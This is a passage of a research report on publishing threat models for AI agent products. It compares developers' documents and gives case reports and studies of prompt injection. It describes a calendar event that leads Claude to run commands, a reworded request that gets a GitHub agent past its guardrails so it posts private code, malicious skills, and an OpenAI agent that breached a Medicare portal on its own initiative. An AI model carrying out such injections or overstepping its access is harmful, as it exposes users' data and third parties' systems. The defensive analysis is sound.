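A separate table combines likelihood and impact for 13 of the threats, and three are rated critical: direct prompt injection, malicious skills, and skills that steal credentials. The nine threats outside the table have no combined rating, including an attack that changes the details the agent passes to a tool, even though the developers rated that attack's residual risk as high.

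The current version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, still rates the same three threats as critical and lists the main fixes as work to be done. Since February, the marketplace has started scanning a skill's code as well as its name, description and similar details, and OpenClaw now runs commands in a sandbox by default. Yet every rating in the table is unchanged. The developers may have judged the improvements too small, since an installed skill still runs with the agent's own privileges, or they may not have revisited the ratings. The version number doesn't show which, because both documents are labeled "1.0-draft", and only the older one has a date.

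In February the developers published the seven search patterns that ClawHub used to flag suspicious skills, and described them as easy to bypass. The current version only summarises what the scanner looks for, which is sensible by Swire's reasoning. It still names six source files that matter most for security and marks five of them as critical, including the code that approves commands and the code that defends against prompt injection. Attackers could find these files anyway because the project is open source, but the list saves them and outside reviewers some searching.

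The biggest change is to what counts as out of scope. The February document says that nothing is explicitly out of scope. The current one refers readers to a security policy that lists reports the developers don't accept as vulnerabilities. The list includes reports about agents that their owners have exposed to the public internet, people who share a gateway (the component that receives messages) without trusting each other, and prompt injection that doesn't get past another boundary.

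OpenClaw's threat model rates prompt injection among its three most serious threats, but its policy excludes reports that demonstrate only prompt injection. These can be consistent if the ratings describe danger to users and the policy describes what the developers will treat as a bug. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for its defence-in-depth features. If an injected message made OpenClaw send a private file through a tool it had permission to use, the owner would suffer serious harm, but the developers might still reject a report of it. Someone who had read only the threat model would expect them to accept it.

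Elsewhere in the documentation, OpenClaw says that its guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway, and tells people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways with separate credentials. A company considering one OpenClaw agent for a whole department would learn from this that the product isn't built for that.

The developers also use their security model to rate flaws. OpenClaw's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a security advisory from May, concerns a faulty check that was supposed to stop the agent from changing its owner's settings. The developers kept the severity at high, even though only the owner could reach the affected function, because their security model doesn't treat the agent as trusted.

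### Apache Magpie and the Alpha-Omega rubric

Apache Magpie is a set of prompts and tools that lets maintainers of open-source projects use an AI agent to sort security reports, review contributions and prepare releases. It runs inside an existing harness, such as Claude Code, on the maintainer's computer. Its threat model (Apache Magpie, 2026) began in May as a STRIDE analysis of Magpie's security features. In October the developers extended it to the whole product and reorganised it to follow a rubric from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project.

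The rubric is a template with 19 parts. A header lists the version, the reviewers and the sources of the claims. The parts on scope, trust boundaries, configurations, inputs, outputs and dependencies describe the system. Others cover the attackers, the claimed and disclaimed properties, what users must do themselves, and common misuses. The rest cover when to revise the model, how to decide whether a report is valid, and which questions remain open. Alpha-Omega's list of ways to break a claim includes memory errors, which don't apply to a collection of prompts. Magpie dropped these and added three that suit agents: an action the user didn't approve, a bypassed check, and code that runs where it shouldn't.

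Magpie's developers claim 36 properties for it. For each, they state the conditions under which it holds, what would show it had failed, how serious a failure would be, and where the claim comes from. One property is "Magpie never sends email; it creates drafts." It applies to Magpie's own mail tools, and a single sent message would violate it. The mail assistant's developer could make the same claim after removing the send tool.

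The first and most important of the 17 disclaimers is that Magpie can't guarantee that the model will follow its instructions. Many disclaimers come with a "false friend", a feature that readers might mistake for protection. For example, Magpie can restrict which internet hosts the agent contacts but doesn't inspect what the agent sends, so data could still leave through an approved host such as github.com.

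The developers also publish fixed rules for handling reports. The person who receives a report works through a list in order and stops at the first match:

1. The report repeats a known non-finding.
2. It concerns an unsupported component.
3. It requires an unsupported configuration.
4. The fault lies in a dependency that Magpie used correctly.
5. The attacker has to control something that Magpie trusts.
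6. The attacker has abilities that the model excludes.
7. A disclaimer covers the problem.
8. The problem breaks a claimed property, so the report is valid.

If nothing matches, the threat model has a gap and the maintainers have to decide. The document works through a report that Magpie's tool for GitLab, a code-hosting service, follows a redirect and sends the user's login token to another site. The tool is supported, the threat model includes attackers on the network, and no disclaimer applies. The problem violates a claim about credentials, so the report is valid and critical.

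The order of the list can weaken a claim. Magpie claims that a project's custom settings can't weaken the safety rules, but it relies on the model, not code, to enforce this. If the model let a setting weaken a rule anyway, the disclaimer about models not following instructions would seem to apply, and it comes before the claim in the list. On a literal reading, a maintainer could close a report of the failure as expected behaviour. A customer who read only the claims would think that Magpie had promised more than it had.

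The developers tested a draft of the rules on about 40 past bug reports, code changes and scanner alerts. Under the draft, the project would have closed reports of three problems it had fixed. The draft listed development tools as unsupported, although one of them had followed file links out of its sandbox. Two disclaimers about weak controls were so broad that they also covered controls the project meant to defend. The developers narrowed all three exclusions, then two more after a further review. Under the revised rules, the project would have closed none of the reports of problems it had fixed.

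The clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers adjusted the rules to fit the same items they used in the test. Magpie also had no published security advisories to include. But the test caught mistakes, and any developer with a few dozen old reports could repeat it. GitHub and OpenClaw don't describe testing their own exclusions this way.

In November the maintainers checked the code and answered eleven open questions. They added five claims and narrowed others to match what the product did. The claim that Magpie sends credentials only over verified encrypted connections now applies to eight named tools, and the maintainers aim to extend it to all tools. This partly addresses Mavaddat's worry about gaps between a threat model and the code. However, the maintainers did the check themselves, and it covers one version of the code.

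Magpie's openness could also help an attacker. The threat model discloses that, for now, changes to the main version of the code don't need a second person's approval, and that marketplace installations come from that version without a signature check. Together, these facts suggest that an attacker could reach many users through one maintainer's account. They also give users a reason to follow the document's advice and install the signed release or pin the version they use. The approval setting is in a public file, so a determined attacker could have learned it anyway.

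Writing a threat model also carries risks. Magpie includes AI tools that help projects draft threat models from their private records of security reports. A public list of known non-findings could reveal a flaw that the project hasn't announced. Someone whose report the project rejected could also plant text asking the AI to add a whole class of problems to that list. Since the list is checked first, one false entry could lead maintainers to dismiss every later report of that kind. To guard against this, Magpie reruns the old reports after each proposed change and rejects any change that would close a report of a problem the project fixed.

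### Google and the other large developers

In 2025 Google published *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, a 17-page paper by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive. They name two main risks, harmful or unintended actions and the disclosure of private information. They argue that developers need both fixed rules and the model's judgement, because rules alone restrict an agent too much and the model's judgement is too easy to manipulate. Their three principles are that agents must have well-defined human controllers, that agents' powers must have limits, and that people must be able to observe agents' actions and plans.

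In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack treats Google's paper as a high-level threat model, although Google doesn't call it one. He thinks it would help buyers choose a provider and decide which protections to add themselves, and he considers it a useful template for other developers. He would have liked Google to separate its responsibilities from its customers' more clearly, and he found its use of "alignment" confusing because an agent might serve the user, the developer or the company that built it into a product.

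Shostack's favourable view of the paper is consistent with his campaign for public threat models, and a buyer might want more from it than he does. The paper describes agents in general. It can help a developer decide what to write, but a principle such as "Agent powers must have limitations" doesn't give researchers a specific claim to test. Chromium's rule about web pages that misuse Chrome's AI features is easier to test.

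The Index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity as of the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields for only one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code asks permission before it edits files or runs most commands, it can write only to the folder where the user started it, and users can turn on a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. These statements are specific enough to test. For example, a researcher could try to make Claude Code write outside the folder.

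OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent covers jailbreaks, hallucinations and cyber capabilities, among other subjects. The agent works in a virtual browser and a terminal with limited network access, and it asks the user before sensitive steps such as making a payment. AgentKit, OpenAI's platform for building agents, leaves more to the customer because most of its guardrails are optional modules.

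Microsoft was among the companies with the most extensive safety reporting, but its Copilot Studio wasn't one of the four products with an agent-specific system card. Customers can use Copilot Studio to build agents that start work when an email arrives and finish it without human involvement. Microsoft can't know what every customer will connect to such an agent, so a threat model for the platform would have to list the protections the customer must supply. Mavaddat praised this kind of shared responsibility document.

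Perplexity disclosed the least of the four. Its Comet browser was one of the most autonomous products in the Index and carried out a task without stopping for approval. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, no outside testing and no description of a sandbox.

### The documents compared

The table groups Shostack's four questions in pairs. The last four rows show the situation at the end of 2025 according to the Index, which has no field for exclusions or residual risk.

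| Product or document | System and threats (questions 1 and 2) | Defences and evidence (questions 3 and 4) | Exclusions | Residual risk in numbers | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Three layers of protection around an agent that may misbehave | No secrets, delayed writes, firewall, logs; no test results | Hardware, cryptography, side and covert channels | None | Undated |
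| OpenClaw | Five trust boundaries and 22 threats | Existing defences and planned fixes; no test results | In a separate security policy | No rates; three threats rated critical | 1.0-draft, undated; earlier 1.0-draft of 4 February 2026 |
| Apache Magpie | Nine trust boundaries and eight kinds of attacker | 36 claimed properties; rules tested on about 40 past items | 17 disclaimers, plus excluded attackers and components | None | 0.9.0.dev at a named commit, November 2026 |
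| Google's paper | Agents in general; harmful actions and data disclosure | Three principles and advice on validation | None in Shostack's account | None in Shostack's account | 2025 |
| Claude Code | Agent with access to files and commands; misuse | Permissions and optional sandbox; tests in a model's system card | No field | Test results for the model | End of 2025 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Hosted browser and terminal; jailbreaks, misuse and other risks | Approval for sensitive steps; agent-specific system card | No field | No field | End of 2025 |
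| Copilot Studio | Platform for building business agents | No agent-specific system card | No field | No field | End of 2025 |
| Comet | Browser agent that acts without approval steps | Research on prompt injection; no evaluation of the product | No field | No field | End of 2025 |

GitHub, OpenClaw and Magpie each describe the limits of a particular product but give no attack success rates. Anthropic publishes rates, but for models in test environments. A buyer can't learn from any of these documents how often a stranger's message would get past a particular product's defenses with its normal harness and default settings. GitHub could narrow this gap by reporting how many planted secrets its inspecting agent misses, and OpenClaw could report how often an injected message leads to an unapproved command.

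The three detailed threat models also come from products for programmers, open-source maintainers and enthusiasts, who are unusually likely to read a threat model. In the Index, the business platforms had the least public safety information, although their customers may connect them to payroll, sales records and company mail. Some developers of these platforms may show a threat model to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot, which sells one such platform, disclosed that an outside firm had tested its agents for weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues did not find the methods or the results.

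## Case reports of disputes and attacks involving agent products

In two disputes in 2026, researchers showed an attack on an agent product, and other people replied that the product was working as designed. In the first, Anthropic had apparently not published the exclusion it relied on. In the second, GitHub had published a detailed threat model four months before the attack became public.

### Claude Desktop Extensions

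Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for using its Claude models on a personal computer. Users can install extensions that connect Claude to a calendar, a mailbox or programs on the same machine. Installing one takes a single click, as with a browser add-on. Chrome runs its add-ons in a sandbox, but Claude's extensions run without one and have full privileges on the computer, so they can read any file, use stored passwords, change system settings and run commands.

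On 9 February 2026, the security company LayerX described an attack on this design in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. An attacker gets an event into the user's calendar that contains instructions to download and run code. When the user later asks Claude to check the latest events and take care of them, Claude reads the event through the calendar extension and follows its instructions through another extension that can run commands. In LayerX's test, Claude did this without asking for confirmation. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

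Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company regards the extensions as a local development tool and says users choose which ones to run and what to allow them to do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts", and recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

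LayerX gave another explanation, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*. It said Anthropic wanted Claude to combine extensions freely, and a fix would have made the agent less useful. The two explanations are compatible, but Anthropic's own statement about permissions is better evidence of its position because LayerX's account is second-hand.

Anthropic makes the usual argument for desktop software, that if someone installs a program and lets it run commands without asking, its maker can't do much about the results. But a user who trusts a calendar extension and a command extension hasn't necessarily agreed to trust everyone who can send an invitation. The danger comes from using the two extensions together, so a user who considers each one separately can easily miss it.

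The severity rating depends on the same disagreement. LayerX assigned the score itself, and under CVSS an attack can score 10 only if it needs no action from the victim. In the demonstration, the user had asked Claude to handle the calendar and, by Anthropic's account, must also have turned off the prompts earlier. Counting either step as action by the victim would lower the score, though it would still be a serious one.

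Neither LayerX nor Infosecurity Magazine cites an earlier public document in which Anthropic stated this exclusion, and the quoted reply gives no version or date for the "current" threat model. Users knew that they had switched off a prompt, but not necessarily that a stranger's calendar event could then run commands on their computer. Cursor's developers had left their customers in a similar position when they rejected a report on the basis of an unpublished threat model.

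Anthropic could have covered the case in one sentence: "If you let an extension run commands without asking, anyone whose text Claude reads may be able to run commands too." A careful user could then have kept the approval prompt for the command extension and switched it off for the calendar. Attackers would have learned little from this warning, since anyone can install an extension and see what it can do, and the warning doesn't identify which users have the vulnerable settings. LayerX's report, which includes the text of its test event, would help an attacker far more.

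Publishing the exclusion wouldn't have ended the disagreement, because LayerX could still have argued that the rule was wrong, as SafeBreach did with Microsoft's rule about administrators. Roy Paz, who led the research at LayerX, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI tools need a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures which layer. Mavaddat has praised documents of this kind.

Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro gave The Decoder a rule of thumb that a threat model could include. An agent should use no more than two of four capabilities at once: communicating with the outside world, reading sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information long term. The mail assistant has all four, because it sends messages, reads private mail, reads strangers' mail and keeps notes between sessions. Schneider doesn't object to people exceeding the limit if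 they take the risk knowingly. Users can't easily do that when the developer doesn't publish what its threat model excludes.

### GitLost

Agentic Workflows, GitHub's service for running AI agents on software projects, had a much fuller public record. GitHub explained the service's threat model in a post on 9 March 2026. It warned that an attacker might mislead an agent through a repository issue, a discussion thread that anyone can usually open on a public project. The misled agent could then hide stolen credentials in public issues and comments. Near the end of the post, GitHub promised further controls, based on whether content was public or private, "in the coming months". A careful reader could infer that these controls didn't exist yet.

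On 6 July, the security company Noma published an attack that used the same entry and exit routes. Levi explains in *GitLost* that the researchers set up a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and posted a comment in reply, and it could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The researchers then opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive and asked about the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its text in a public comment.

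GitHub's guardrails initially blocked the request. The researchers varied the wording until a small change made the request look like part of the existing task, and the agent complied. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that the researchers used their own repositories, so no outside organisation lost any data.

MCP Directory's *GitLost* uses the configuration files that Noma published to show how the text got past several working defences. The workflow's owner had allowed each step involved. The agent had read-only access to GitHub, and the only change it could request was a comment. GitHub's checks removed links and login tokens, but the leaked file was ordinary text, and nothing compared the comment's contents with the repository they came from.

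It is less clear which guardrail the new wording defeated. Expert Insights attributes the first refusals to the AI model, while MCP Directory says the researchers got past the separate AI check on the agent's output. If only the model's own refusal failed, a customer would want to know why the separate check didn't stop the leak.

### Whether GitHub's threat model covered the attack

Several developers replying to Noma's public demonstration argued that GitHub had no vulnerability. The researchers had created an access token that covered private repositories and given it to an agent that answered strangers. GitHub's documentation partly supports this objection. According to GitHub, the agent can by default read only the repository it works in and public ones, and customers must set up extra authorisation before it can read other private repositories. Expert Insights called the workflow misconfigured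 and pointed out that GitHub already advised customers to grant as few permissions as possible.

MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it is testing. It thinks the important question is how many real organisations have given a broad token to an agent that also reacts to public issues. It would bet on "more than zero" but has no figure. It is also unclear how easily an outsider could start the workflow. Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait for automation to assign it, but MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. An organisation that assigns issues by hand would have had one more chance to notice the odd request.

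GitHub had covered the general threat, including the risk of granting too many permissions, but customers can't learn from its threat model which permissions are dangerous together. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the problem as a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. The agent could read private data, took in text from strangers, and could publish its answer.

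A customer could arrive at this combination by following GitHub's own instructions. Its documentation describes a filter, called lockdown mode, that hides content written by people who aren't allowed to change the project. GitHub warns that, without the filter, outsiders could trick the AI into revealing internal data. But it lists sorting incoming issues as a safe reason to switch the filter off, provided the workflow has suitable controls. Elsewhere, GitHub explains how to give an agent a token for other private repositories. The agent can then read everything the token can reach, unless the customer narrows that access. Both pages are undated, so they may not have existed in this form before July.

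Mavaddat's warning about secure components in insecure systems fits this case. Each instruction is reasonable alone, but a customer who combined them could expose private code. GitHub could have warned customers about the combination directly: "If a workflow can read private repositories and post in public, an outsider may be able to publish what it reads." GitHub hinted at this in the March post, but worded it as a promise of new features. Customers tend to read such a promise as good news, even when it also describes a current gap.

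GitHub's response to the disclosure was limited. GitHub knew that Noma would publish but didn't answer The Register's questions, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing access keys between repositories, and GitHub hadn't added it by early July. Kiteworks, which sells a competing approach to agent security, says in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards, but doesn't say what changed. In September, GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explained how to limit an agent to chosen repositories. By default, an agent could still access everything its token could reach, and the page had no warning about agents that reply in public.

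### Whether GitHub's threat model helped Noma

The threat model came out four months before the attack, so it could have helped whoever carried it out. A reader in March could have noticed that GitHub listed issues as a way for malicious instructions to get in and comments as a way for data to get out, and that it had not yet added controls for private content.

Other facts better explain how Noma found the weakness. Levi says the work began after the product's launch, when he wondered what the agent would do when it read something it shouldn't trust. Anyone who had heard of prompt injection could have asked that. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma had also used special keywords to get past a model's defences in earlier research, called GrafanaGhost and published in April. Noma therefore already had a method,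 and it could test variations on its own repositories for as long as it liked.

The threat model may still have saved the researchers time, for example by showing them that GitHub removed login tokens from the output, so a leak of ordinary text was more likely to work. Nobody has reported that it helped them. If it did, they used it as Kohnfelder and Shostack hope researchers will, since they told GitHub about the problem before they told the public. But publication makes customers safer in this way only if the developer acts on the reports, and GitHub seems to have left the default unchanged two months later.

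### The malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

If criminals had started uploading malicious skills to OpenClaw's marketplace soon after its developers published their threat model, that would be the most direct evidence that publishing a threat model helps attackers.

The dates don't fit that account. The security company Koi reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026, and the earliest dated version of the threat model is from 4 February. Whoever uploaded those skills could not have learned from it, and its entry on malicious skills described attacks that were already happening.

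An attacker uploading a skill after 4 February could have read the marketplace's published search patterns and written the skill to avoid them. Checking whether this happened would require comparing how many of the skills uploaded before and after that date the patterns would have caught. A fall would not be enough to show that the document was responsible, because attackers also learn from having their skills flagged, and those who write add-ons for an open-source project can often read its scanner's code.

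An earlier threat model might have helped users more than attackers. Attackers had clearly worked out by January that skills ran with all of the agent's privileges, but many users probably had not. Someone installing a calendar skill could easily assume that it had access only to the calendar.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Disputes like LayerX's begin with a real demonstration, but many maintainers of open-source software receive a stream of reports that sound serious and describe no actual flaw. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability.

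CNCF and OpenSSF recommend threat models as part of the response to bad reports, but curl's experience suggests that threat models have a limited effect on how many arrive. The project's public disclosure policy already listed kinds of problems that it didn't consider vulnerabilities. People who submit a model's output without checking it are unlikely to compare it with a policy first.

A published exclusion can still speed up replies, as Chromium's FAQ links do, but neither CNCF nor OpenSSF has shown how much time this saves. Magpie's developers tested whether their rules would wrongly dismiss real problems, but they did not measure how many hours the rules would save on false reports.

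The effect of publishing a threat model would be hard to measure at curl now, because the loss of the reward would be the obvious cause of any fall in bad reports after January. A project that kept its reward and published a threat model would be a better test, particularly if it recorded the minutes spent on each report before and after publication.

Publishing a threat model might also make some false reports harder to dismiss. A reporter can give the threat model to a language model and ask it to write a report claiming that the product violates one of the stated properties. The report may be just as false as others but look more like something the maintainers have promised to fix. Asking for a test that reproduces the failure would filter out many of these reports, since a stated property should be specific enough to test.

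Maintainers also risk dismissing valid reports, because an exclusion that lets them close a worthless report in one minute can lead them to close one like LayerX's just as quickly. For example, the rule "the user must have granted permission" would apply both to a reporter who attacked his own computer and to one who found that a stranger's calendar event could run code. Magpie replays old reports against each new exclusion, but this would catch the mistake only if the old reports included a similar case.

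### An agent that broke in without an attacker

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Unlike in the calendar attack and GitLost, no outsider planted instructions for the agent to find.

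A list of attackers that begins with strangers, suppliers and insiders would miss such a case. GitHub's threat model comes closer to covering it, because it treats the agent as untrusted even when nobody has tampered with it. GitHub writes that agents are "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means" and have many tricks for doing so.

Most of GitHub's measures protect the customer who runs the agent. The Medicare portal belonged to somebody who hadn't bought the product or agreed to its terms. A threat model that lists only the customer's data and accounts as assets leaves out systems like the portal. The developer should add other people's systems to the list and name the agent as a possible source of harm to them.

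The mail assistant could cause a small version of the same problem. If the user asks it to find an old invoice and the supplier's website rejects the login, the assistant might notice that each invoice has a number in its web address, try a few other numbers and download another customer's invoice. Neither the user nor an attacker told it to do this. STRIDE would class the result as information disclosure, but a team that considered only outside attackers when going through the six categories might never think of it.

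The developer could claim that the assistant opens only addresses that appear in the user's messages or on an approved list, and enforce this in the harness. It could then state what it does not guarantee: "Within an approved site, the assistant may try routes that you did not intend." A website owner could use both statements to decide whether to allow the assistant.

The roadmap objection has less force here, because nobody planned the accident and so nobody could have used the document to prepare for it. Someone who wanted to misuse the assistant might learn from the document that it is good at getting around obstacles, but would probably find that out by using it. A public threat model wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agent from entering the portal, but it could have included a promise to tell the owners of affected systems within a fixed number of days. The Australian government, which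 knew nothing about the incident for months, would then have had a specific commitment to hold the company to.

### How these cases became public

LayerX and Noma both sell security products, and they chose which findings to publicise and what to call them. Their business gives them a reason to prefer a severity score of 10 to one of 9, and to call a risky configuration a vulnerability. The developers have the opposite incentive. The known cases therefore aren't a fair sample of what goes wrong with agents, although these incentives don't make either side's account false.

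Attacks that publication prevented are even harder to find. If a company read GitHub's post in March and narrowed its agent's token, GitLost would not have affected it, and journalists would have had nothing to report. Criminals who found useful information in a threat model would also have no reason to say so. A few cases can rule out a particular explanation, as the dates do for the first malicious OpenClaw skills, and the calendar dispute shows that an unpublished exclusion can matter to customers. Estimating how often publication prevents or assists an attack would require a list of agent products drawn up before anyone knew which ones would be attacked.

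## Experiments and field data on what attackers gain from disclosure

The most direct way to measure how much a threat model helps attackers would be to give two groups of attackers the same agent product, show only one group its threat model, and compare their success. Researchers have run similar experiments, but they gave the better-informed attackers the product's internal instructions, knowledge of one particular defence, or the chance to watch each attempt and try again, instead of a threat model. Field studies cover real attackers, but mostly measure what happens after someone discloses a flaw rather than a design.

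### Tests of informed and uninformed attackers

Researchers use the word "adaptive" for two kinds of attacker. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), an adaptive attacker knows the defence and writes injections to evade it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker sees only the outcome of each attempt and revises the next one. A published threat model could give attackers some of the knowledge that Shaw's definition assumes, but anyone with an account can already watch outcomes. A high success rate for "adaptive" attackers therefore isn't necessarily an argument against publishing.

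In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured most directly how much inside knowledge helps attackers. They built simulated versions of five coding agents, including Cursor and Copilot, from the products' leaked internal prompts, the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness gives the model. All five ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the attacks tried to make them execute malicious commands. The attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time without the internal prompt, 71 percent with partial prompts from public sources, and 70 percent with the full prompt.

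A rise from 20 to 70 percent is an uplift of 250 percent. Customers would have to cut their exposed use by 71 percent to offset it, by the formula *u* = *d*/(1 − *d*). But once parts of the prompts were public, the rest gave attackers no further uplift.

An internal prompt is also much more specific than a threat model. If the mail assistant's developer writes that the model is told to ignore commands in messages, attackers learn that the rule exists. Publishing the prompt would give them the rule's exact wording, which they could then work around. The experiment is therefore a good reason to leave the prompt out of a public threat model, but a weaker reason to withhold the threat model itself.

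Some facts help attackers much less. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), knowing the correct names of the user and the model raised attack success by 4.1 percent, compared with a baseline rate of about 13 percent. Wrong guesses lowered the success rate slightly. A threat model would often include the name of the language model, but not the user's name.

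*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for medical AI systems on 100 cases. One attacker knew the defence and aimed three attacks at different steps of it. These attacks succeeded in 3 to 14 percent of cases. A second attacker instead rewrote the text up to five times after seeing the system's answers, and succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases.

Feedback seems to have helped attackers more than knowledge did. The defence cut the informed attacker's success rate by 71 to 84 percent, but the persistent attacker's by only 46 to 60 percent. These relative reductions are a fairer comparison than success rates under the defence, because the persistent attacker was also stronger with no defence, succeeding in 54 to 84 percent of attempts against the informed attacker's 19 to 52 percent. The result covers only one model and 100 cases, and neither attacker combined knowledge with feedback,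 as someone with both a public threat model and a trial account could.

Knowing how a defence works may help attackers less when it operates outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, one such defence. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. Knowing about a defence shouldn't make an attacker worse, so the tailored attack was probably a poor one. The paper acknowledges this possibility, since it used a single handwritten attack on one weak model. It also cites tests of defences inside the model, where adaptive attacks raised the success rate from almost zero to over 90 percent. The setups differ too much for a precise comparison, but the direction of the difference fits Kerckhoffs's principle.

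| Experiment | What the better-informed attackers had | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The full internal prompt, compared with none of it | 20% | 70% |
| Xie and colleagues | The full internal prompt, compared with public parts | 71% | 70% |
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | An attack tailored to Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

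Many other studies compare a fixed list of attacks with attacks optimised against a particular defence. Shaw cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for the finding that defences which look strong against fixed attacks often fail against optimised ones. These comparisons can't isolate how much knowing the defence helps an attacker, because the optimised attacks also involve more effort and more attempts.

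Attackers often succeed without knowing the defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers developed attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then tried them on defended versions. Three of the four defences that consisted of text in the model's context were only marginally successful, so keeping them secret would have achieved little.

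*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The AI attacker learned only from the defender's responses, over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

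### Attempts, competitions and measurement errors

Attackers can succeed much more often when they have more attempts, even if nothing is disclosed to them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both the strongest attacker and the most resistant defender. The attacks succeeded 13 percent of the time when the attacker could make 150 queries and 34 percent at the maximum budget. Attackers also did better when they could read the defender's reasoning as it worked, but a threat model would not give them that access.

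A developer who hosts the mail assistant can limit how many suspicious messages an account receives before someone investigates. Such a limit also makes published information more useful to attackers, because they have fewer attempts and can use the information to avoid paths that the developer has guarded.

Public competitions have tested agents against many attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contestants got agents to break their policies on a wide scale. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) used an email assistant much like the running example. Contestants could revise their messages after each attempt, and detection systems blocked many of the messages that had got the assistant to call its send tool. Neither result compares contestants who had a description of the defences with contestants who didn't.

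The organisers of a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), collected 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. They published the test software but withheld most of the attack texts. They gave participating AI companies the complete attacks on their own models and gave British and American government institutes everything. An agent developer could likewise publish its test method and success rates without the text of the successful attacks.

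Measuring uplift also requires counting successful attacks correctly. Shaw audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 injections never reached the agent, although the software counted each as an attempted attack. The software also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was doing what the user had asked. Correct scoring of the same runs reduced the success rate from 21.7 to 1.2 percent. An error of about 20 percentage points could easily hide a real effect of publishing a threat model or produce a false one.

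A reliable experiment would also have to be large. Suppose attacks succeed 10 percent of the time without publication and 12.5 percent with it, an increase large enough to cancel the benefit of a 20 percent cut in exposed use. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 2,500 attempts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The organisers of a public competition could run such an experiment by giving the product's threat model to a randomly chosen half of the contestants. They would need more attempts if each contestant made many similar ones.

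### Field studies of disclosed flaws

For *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, collected in 2006 and 2007. They compared vulnerabilities disclosed publicly at once with those reported first to the vendor or a security organisation. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner.

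In their summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham say attacks ended earlier because defenders who heard about the flaw sooner protected themselves sooner, and attackers moved on. They therefore don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. They also found that immediate disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

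The people who found each flaw chose how to disclose it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, someone might go public because the vendor had ignored a private report, and that flaw would have stayed open longer anyway. Alerts also record suspicious traffic, not any damage it caused.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet to attract attackers. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so hostile traffic is easier to identify. The data cover 328 vulnerabilities over nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Some vulnerabilities were still secret, others were public without a patch, and most had a patch.

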